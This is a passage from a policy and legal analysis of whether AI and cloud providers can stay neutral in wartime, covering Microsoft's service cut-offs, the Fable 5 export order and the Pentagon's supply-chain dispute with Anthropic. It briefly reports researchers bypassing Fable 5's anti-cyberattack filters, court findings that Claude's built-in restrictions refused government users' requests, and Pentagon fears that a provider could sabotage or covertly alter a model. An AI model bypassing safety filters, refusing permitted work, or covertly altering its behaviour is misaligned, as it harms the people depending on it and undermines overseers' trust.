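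Milward gave the same British committee a more reassuring view of American suppliers in general. When an MP asked whether Britain should worry after Trump's threats over Greenland, Milward said that Microsoft's data centres were "not on wheels" and that Washington had an interest in exporting American technology (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). Both points are fair, but the prosecutor lost an email account even though no data centre was moved, and the American interest in exports did not prevent the order.

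### An Indian refinery on a European list

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in Gujarat and supplies about 7% of India's petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in a new round of sanctions over the war in Ukraine, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to the company. Employees lost access to their work email and company data, and Nayara turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, so they could communicate.

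Nayara took Microsoft to the Delhi High Court, arguing that the suspension breached their contract (WorldECR 2025). It pointed out that Microsoft was American, Nayara was Indian, and neither country's law required the cut-off. Microsoft restored all services on 30 July, shortly before the hearing. The court recorded that the immediate problem was over and let Nayara return if it recurred (ThePrint's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara, lawsuit disposed of* (2025)). The court never had to decide whether the suspension was lawful, though Nayara described the outcome as a ruling in its favour.

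Microsoft probably chose to cut off one refinery, Nayara, rather than risk violating EU sanctions. Those sanctions bind an American company's European subsidiaries and the business it does in Europe, though not all its operations worldwide. The EU did not remove Nayara from its sanctions list before the service returned, so Microsoft had either found a lawful way to continue or decided that the Indian lawsuit was the greater risk. Microsoft said it was discussing "service continuity" with the EU.

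The cut-off was only one of Nayara's problems. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reports that the refinery also had to reduce production because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts. Still, India learned that a European decision could interrupt an American service to an important company in India. It also learned that an Indian court could help restore the service within days, at least when the provider had a subsidiary and many customers in the country.

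### The Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft made its clearest choice on 25 September 2025, when it disabled some of an Israeli military unit's cloud storage and AI services. The Guardian had reported on 6 August that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls from mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Lawfare identifies it as Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit.

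No sanctions required Microsoft's decision, and Israel was an ally of the company's home state. Smith told employees that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" and could decide what to offer its customers (Smith, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He based the decision on the company's standard terms, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In principle that rule applies to every government, so this case comes closer to impartiality than the others.

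The rule was hard to apply because Microsoft also promises customers privacy, so it did not look at the unit's data. It relied instead on its own business records, which showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not obtain. A government whose employees did not talk to journalists might have broken the same rule without consequences.

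The cut-off was also limited. Microsoft says in its closing report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, that it still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. It also notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor. The Decoder objects in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* that the investigation never examined the contents of the data.

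Microsoft has promised stricter checks before it signs contracts for national security work, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. If these measures worked, they would be more useful than cutting off service, because a military customer would know the limits before it depended on the service.

Microsoft's decision about a foreign army may also have unintentionally created a problem for its own government. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported that the loss of access was complicating an American prosecution. The defendant, a man from Gaza accused of taking part in the attacks of 7 October 2023, had asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings.

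### Why ICANN could refuse

On 28 February 2022, Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, made a far more drastic request. He wrote to ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, asking it to revoke Russia's national domains, including .ru, and to shut down the Russian servers that help computers find internet addresses.

ICANN refused on 2 March. Its chief executive, Göran Marby, replied that it had "no sanction-levying authority" and that its job was to keep the internet working. The organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe also declined to act against Russia. But two American companies that carry internet traffic, Cogent and Lumen, cut off Russian customers within days, so not everyone in the industry shared ICANN's view.

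ICANN had an advantage over SWIFT because the government that wanted Russia disconnected had no legal power over ICANN. The United States had that power but did not demand that Russia be disconnected. Farrell and Newman explain that Washington had long avoided using the internet as a chokepoint. It wanted American technology companies to grow abroad, and it could hardly tell other governments to leave the internet alone while interfering with it for political ends. It even wrote exceptions into its Iran sanctions so that technology companies could support open communication there.

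The US government had also given up some of its control over ICANN, which once worked under a Commerce Department contract that gave Washington an implicit veto. The contract ended in 2016, after years of complaints from other countries. But ICANN is still a California corporation, subject to US law, including sanctions.

ICANN's power would also have been hard to use without destroying it. Removing .ru would have made Russian websites difficult to reach, but it would not have disconnected Russian computers from the internet. Network operators follow ICANN's list of domains because they find it useful to share one. Russia had been preparing for a separate system since 2019, and other countries might have followed if ICANN had started deleting the domains of states at war. That might have split the network ICANN exists to hold together, whereas SWIFT can expel a few banks and remain useful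 to its other members.

An AI provider has little of this protection, because it can close one customer's account without damaging the service for anybody else. That makes a government more likely to ask it to do so. The American self-restraint that Farrell and Newman described in 2019 has also weakened, as the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed. ICANN has shown that an organisation can refuse a belligerent's request, but it has not had to refuse an order from Washington to disconnect a rival power.

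### Model providers and Chinese customers

American model providers have restricted Chinese customers even in peacetime. OpenAI has never officially offered its services in China, but developers there found ways to connect. In June 2024 it warned them that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places, and it began doing so on 9 July. Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies quickly offered the affected developers deals to switch to their models.

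Anthropic went further in September 2025. It barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore lost access. Anthropic argued that such companies could be forced to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services, and could use its models to help China's military and develop competing AI. Amodei later put the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

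US law did not require either ban at the time. Export controls covered advanced chips, but they did not generally prohibit a Chinese company from paying to use an American chatbot. China also requires public AI services to register with the authorities, and foreign providers would have struggled to get approval. That may explain why OpenAI never opened there, but not Anthropic's ownership rule, which applies to companies far outside China.

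The bans also varied between companies. When OpenAI blocked its Chinese users in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure data centres in other countries. The law probably did not decide the matter, since two American companies treated access to the same models differently.

Anthropic's policy resembles a sanction in form, because it restricts customers based on who owns them, regardless of what they use the model for. It covers a Chinese-owned toy company but not an American arms manufacturer. A provider may have good reasons for such a rule, but if a war over Taiwan began, it would already have refused one side's companies, so Beijing would have little reason to believe a promise of equal treatment made after the fighting started.

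## Can a government stop a provider from serving the other side?

Anthropic chose to bar Chinese-owned companies, but it had to obey the US government's order of June 2026, and did so the same evening. The order concerned cybersecurity, not a war between great powers, but it shows how quickly a home government can cut off a model provider's customers, even on doubtful legal authority.

### What counts as an export

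The main American law is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company exports an item when it sends or takes it out of the United States, including by email.

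An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, US law treats this as an export to India. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US is called a "deemed export". A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. AI companies employ many such people, so a strict control on a model could shut out some of the researchers who built it.

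Companies can usually learn from published rules whether they need a licence. But BIS can also write privately to a single company to tell it that it now needs one for a particular kind of transaction. These "is-informed" letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The company may apply for a licence, but it must stop those transactions until it gets one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often published broader restrictions later.

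Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can also declare a national emergency over a foreign threat and then block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury uses this law for most sanctions, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. However, Congress has exempted "informational materials" from IEEPA, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under the law.

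Neither export controls nor sanctions fit AI models neatly. Export controls can take effect overnight, but Congress wrote them for things that pass from one party to another. Sanctions can cover services but not information, and a model's answer is arguably both.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5, with fewer filters, went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

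Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way around Fable's filters. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A day of hurried discussions followed.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from supplying either model without a licence to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

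Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online. Even a check at login might not have been enough, because many businesses connect models to internal tools that send requests automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that foreign employees' use of the models through such tools could also count as a deemed export.

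Lutnick wrote that he saw a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. This fits the reported trigger, since a foreign intelligence service could use a bypass to look for flaws in American systems. But he did not say which intelligence uses he had in mind or explain why the restriction had to cover Canadians.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said the bypass could produce a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and reported that all eight could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic had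 an interest in that result, though more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already supported the company in an open letter on 14 June.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and negotiations continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the public model, stayed offline. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

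In return, Anthropic announced a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing for government research. Lutnick said the talks had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Such a statement from its government would make it harder for a provider to persuade foreign customers that it is neutral.

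During the shutdown, Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If this leads to a reliable way to verify them, the government could cut off foreigners next time without disrupting Americans. A similar order would then have fewer drawbacks for the government and would probably be more likely.

### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

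Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets it send an "is-informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Ordinary customers sent questions to machines that Anthropic controls or rents and got answers back, but they never received Fable 5's weights (its trained parameters). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology.

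In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. It added in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. The advisory opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) appeared on 30 June.

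The government could reply that a model differs from older software because of distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. A foreign laboratory that collects enough answers can copy some of Fable's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The comparison would be somewhat weaker if distillation proved much easier than reconstructing source code.

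Under a narrower theory, the government would control the model's answers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) suggests that some answers could count as technology if they contain information necessary for, say, developing cyberattack software. The user clearly receives an answer, so the government would not have to prove that using a model is the same as obtaining it. This theory supports banning dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Lutnick's letter named the models and did not mention particular answers.

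The legal authority therefore depends on what exactly the government tries to restrict:

| What the government restricts | Who loses access | How well existing export law fits |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Foreign buyers, and foreign staff who handle the weights | Well, because somebody receives the model |
| Particular dangerous answers | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguably, if the answer contains controlled technology |
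| All use of a model over the network | Every foreign user | Poorly, on BIS's earlier opinions |
| Renting controlled chips over the network | Foreign cloud customers | Poorly, because BIS has not treated cloud computing as an export |

The order's breadth was another weakness. Section 744.22 concerns particular countries and users, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it against every foreign person, although it accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had some factual basis. Four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked Lutnick in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether he had followed the consultation and public notice steps in section 4817.

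The government also has a reasonable case. Loveless points out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that a cautious official would stop a dangerous transfer first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. The critics seem to have the better reading of the existing rules, but they could still have lost in court.

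No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June because it had built its product on Fable 5. It argued that the order exceeded both the export statute and IEEPA, and that the models and their answers were informational materials. It also cited the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Another commerce secretary could use the government's legal theory again, since no court has ruled against it.

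Congress may make the argument unnecessary by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences when foreigners use controlled items over a network. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). In late June it was still awaiting action in the Senate Banking Committee.

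The bill would affect compute operators most, because its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they are barred from buying. A cloud company that wanted to keep serving both sides in a war would lose its best legal argument. The vote also suggests that in January many lawmakers thought Commerce lacked this power. But given the large majority in one chamber, Congress might grant that power quickly in a crisis.

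### Approval before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary system for examining new models. The National Security Agency leads classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

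According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, nobody has defined "trusted partner", and no deadline requires the government or the developer to give the wider public access to the model.

OpenAI had planned a general release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but at the government's request it offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

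The administration reportedly finished the detailed testing framework in early August and kept it secret. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether companies that follow it may share models with foreign governments. A provider that wanted to reassure Brazil by letting Brazilian officials test its next model could not tell from any public rule whether Washington would object.

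*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, reaches much the same conclusion. Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, had said in May that the administration was studying a similar system, a review like the one for new drugs.

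A developer that skips the review breaks no law. But "licensing" seems a fair description for the leading American companies, because they would be releasing a model knowing that Commerce could withdraw it within hours. They also lack some protections that a formal system would normally provide, such as published criteria and a way to appeal.

Just Security notes that leading developers can gain from an arrangement that treats them as trusted insiders and makes it harder for smaller companies to compete. Such an arrangement affects whether a provider would want to be neutral as well as whether the law would let it. A company that needs its government's goodwill for each new model has a strong reason not to insist on serving a country that government dislikes.

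Rasser proposes an independent agency that would review emergencies within 72 hours and issue written findings that courts could check. Foreign customers would then have a better idea of when to expect a cut-off. The agency would not protect customers in an enemy country, because a war would be grounds for the national security finding.

### The same order in a war

Anthropic's compliance shows that a government doesn't need settled legal authority to interrupt a service. The company said publicly that the order was wrong, and it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk. It still obeyed within hours because it risked prosecution if it refused. If it had promised a Chinese customer uninterrupted service, it would have broken that promise the same evening. Legion sued eleven days later, too late to help anyone who needed the model that week.

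The case is weaker evidence about how a provider committed to neutrality would behave. Anthropic already refused Chinese-owned customers, and days before the letter its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. A company with large revenues in China might have resisted longer or gone to court at once, but it would still have faced the same penalties while it waited for a ruling.

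Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* warns against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, since the motive was probably cybersecurity. That may well be right. A foreign hospital that depends on a model would lose access whatever the motive, but the motive matters for predicting what Washington would do next, because an accidental cut-off of allies is little evidence of whether it would choose to cut them off in a war.

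An order against China during a war over Taiwan would have a stronger legal basis than the June order did. It could name China, which section 744.22 already covers, and the Treasury could add sanctions on services. The argument about remote access would remain, but a judge would probably be reluctant to restore an enemy's service during the case.

The pressure to lift the order would also be weaker. In June both sides wanted a quick settlement, partly because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. During a war, officials would still want allies and neutral countries to trust the industry, but would hardly care whether Chinese customers did.

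Stopping the service would not leave the other side without AI. The June order covered two models from one company, and customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. To cut off American models, a wartime order would have to cover every American provider, and China would still have its own models and data centres. Chinese agents might also keep using American models through accounts in other people's names, as Russian units did with Starlink terminals. Finding those accounts is much harder for a government than making a provider close the ones it already recognises as the enemy's.

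A provider determined to be impartial might respond to a ban on serving China by switching the model off for everybody, as Anthropic did in June. That would treat both sides equally, but only for as long as the provider's home government tolerated losing the service too. If American forces depended on the model, the government would probably order the provider to turn it back on.

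## Can a government force a provider to serve its own side?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold two of its models. Earlier that year it had threatened to order the company to supply the military on terms Anthropic had refused. That threat relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. A provider that wanted to stay out of a war would have to withstand both kinds of order.

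### What the Defense Production Act allows

In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers to make AI developers report on their training and safety tests, in an order since rescinded. The powers to compel supply are in another part of the Act, Title I. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the strength of the Title I powers depends on what the government demands.

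Under the Defense Production Act, the president has settled legal authority to require companies to fill government orders before any others. The Pentagon regularly uses this power, including for software and IT services. Suppose a compute operator has rented out all its chips when the US Navy orders a third of them for a month. The operator would have to take those chips from other customers, even if it had promised everyone equal service. Those customers could not collect damages for the broken promise, because the Act shields companies from liability for complying.

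The president can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by any company he finds capable, and allocate services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has rarely used allocation otherwise, so the limits of that power are largely untested.

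The main uncertainty is whether the government can demand something a company does not already sell. Some federal agencies believe it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court cited by Rozenshtein, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for "a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. That exception would probably not help a provider that refuses military customers, because it already provides the same service to civilian ones.

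A demand to remove restrictions from a contract is harder to classify. The government could argue that an unrestricted model is the same product on different terms, because its weights don't change. The provider could reply that it has never sold an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation power arguably favours the government. He later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a related case, so he was not inclined to exaggerate the Pentagon's powers.

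Forcing a company to retrain its model is the most doubtful use of the Act, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts have recently been sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous laws. The company could also argue that being made to train a model against its values violates its freedom of speech, a question no court has settled.

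The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused to issue such an order, finding that the government sought authority "that Congress chose not to confer". In California, a judge ordered Apple to write the software, but the FBI found another way into the phone and withdrew before any appeal. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which lets it compel companies to do some things, though it is unclear whether the act covers forcing a provider to serve the government's side.

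A company that received such an order would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, since wilful refusal is a crime. The army might therefore have the model before a judge ruled.

Congress had last extended the Act through September 2026. It seems to have stayed in force after that, because the administration announced up to $150 million in new Title III funding in October (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). That money subsidises refineries and compels nobody, but Titles I and III have shared an expiry date, so the powers to compel supply probably continued too. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used an ever wider definition of national defence to subsidise favoured industries, though a government at war with China would not need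 to widen it.

### Seizing mills and networks

The Supreme Court set the best-known limit on these powers in 1952. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Court ruled six to three against him because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Congress had considered granting a similar power five years earlier but left it out of the law it passed.

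The ruling protects a provider from seizure by a president acting alone, but does little once Congress has authorised the seizure. One statute lets the president, in wartime or when war is imminent, order products from manufacturers and take possession of a plant if its owner refuses. Its drafters had factories in mind, and nobody has tested whether it covers data centres.

Congress has been more explicit about communications. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close wire communication facilities or put them under government control after proclaiming a war or "threat of war" involving the United States. The owners are entitled to fair compensation. He can do the same to radio stations in a wider range of emergencies or to preserve American neutrality, which was the purpose of the takeovers at Tuckerton and Sayville. In 1918, under an earlier law, the government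 took over the telephone and telegraph companies and ran them for a year.

It is uncertain how far section 706 applies to AI. A fibre-optic cable that carries a question to a model is plainly a communication facility. The chips that compute the answer are harder to fit into the definition, for the same reason that a targeting model is hard to treat as a telegraph under the 1907 rules. But a government that controlled the cables could cut off a provider's foreign customers without touching the chips. To have the provider work for its army, the government would need the Defense Production Act or the provider's consent.

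### Two restrictions on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. Anthropic allowed the Pentagon uses that it did not allow ordinary customers, including some offensive cyber operations. But its terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

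That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar language into all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself.

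Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either treat Claude as too dangerous to use, by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shutting it out of government work, or treat Claude as too important to do without, by using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide it without the restrictions.

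Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon and some other agencies. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Defense Production Act. On 3 March Hegseth made the designation formal under two separate statutes.

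### The Pentagon's reasons and Anthropic's answers

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that a supplier whose terms go beyond the law gives itself an "operational veto" over the armed forces. He also said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception, which an officer facing an incoming attack might not have time to do.

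Michael also thought the company had become hostile. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation when talking to a software contractor, and the company had taken the dispute to the press during private negotiations. The Pentagon could not see inside the model, and Michael feared that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour during the fighting, or hide something in a later version.

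Outside supporters make the general case more calmly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

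Anthropic had a good answer to the fear of sabotage. Once it delivers a model to the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read the users' questions, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version and decide when to use it. The government later stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued only that the company might corrupt a future version. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question, and he had offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

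The Pentagon's worry about needing a supplier's permission was still reasonable, because a commander who has planned around a model has no time to renegotiate its terms during a battle. But this worry better justifies choosing another supplier than treating this one as a saboteur.

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under one of the statutes. The courts reached opposite results.

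| | San Francisco court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Does it cover a restriction the supplier openly insists on? | No, only covert sabotage or subversion | Yes, whatever the supplier's motive |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
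| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. The statute before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. She held that a company does not become an adversary by defending a contract term in public. She also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own warning, because Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation that they were "very close" to a deal. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

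Anthropic lost one argument, which drew on the steel seizure case. It claimed that the president had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. Her judgment also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

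In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute lists several dangers, including sabotage, and ends the list with "or otherwise manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The decision therefore depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court.

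The majority relied on the model's behaviour as well as the contract. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's finding that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Lin had described one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

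Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the statute's wording and history that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a supply-chain risk. Her interpretation seems to fit the statute's list better, since "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also argues that the legislative history contradicts the majority's dictionary-based reading.

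The different wording of the statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about what counts as a risk, but not why one found that the Pentagon was punishing speech and the other that it was enforcing a contract term. The September ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain, because the government needs only one valid designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks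 Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment.

### What a refusal would cost in a war

Anthropic's dispute with its own government was about particular uses of its model. The company was not trying to be neutral between states, since it already refused Chinese-owned customers and let American agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence work. One of its two restrictions protected only Americans, so it gave foreign governments no reassurance.

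A neutral provider would refuse far more than Anthropic did. It might bar every army from using its model to choose targets because it sincerely wanted to treat the United States and China alike. If an American contractor had built that model into a Pentagon system, the provider would be restricting the system much as Anthropic did. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, its good motive would not protect it from a designation. The April order also suggests that judges would give its financial losses little weight during a war. That order came during a regional war with Iran, and judges would probably defer even more if American forces were fighting China.

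Exclusion most hurts companies that want the government's business. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the designation and the wider ban together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A provider that never wanted military customers would lose less, although some contractors might drop it to avoid trouble with the Pentagon. Excluding that provider also wouldn't give the army its model, so the government would have more reason to use the Defense Production Act.

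Whether a government forced a provider to serve its side would depend on the alternatives. Hegseth told Amodei he had many other suppliers, and Rozenshtein notes that other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The government might leave a neutral provider alone if a competitor offered something just as good. It would be much less tolerant of a company with the best model, or of one with spare chips after fighting had stopped production in Taiwan.

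A provider might also decide to become neutral after it has delivered models that it cannot withdraw. Anthropic, for example, could not have withdrawn the Pentagon's copies of Claude. A provider in that position cannot credibly promise an enemy of the United States that American forces will lose access to those models.

### Demands a provider may not mention

A provider can serve its government's side by handing over what its customers have typed or stored, even if it runs nothing for the army. Suppose a Chinese shipping line plans its freight routes with a US company's model that runs on servers in Singapore. American intelligence could learn a good deal from the shipping line's questions.

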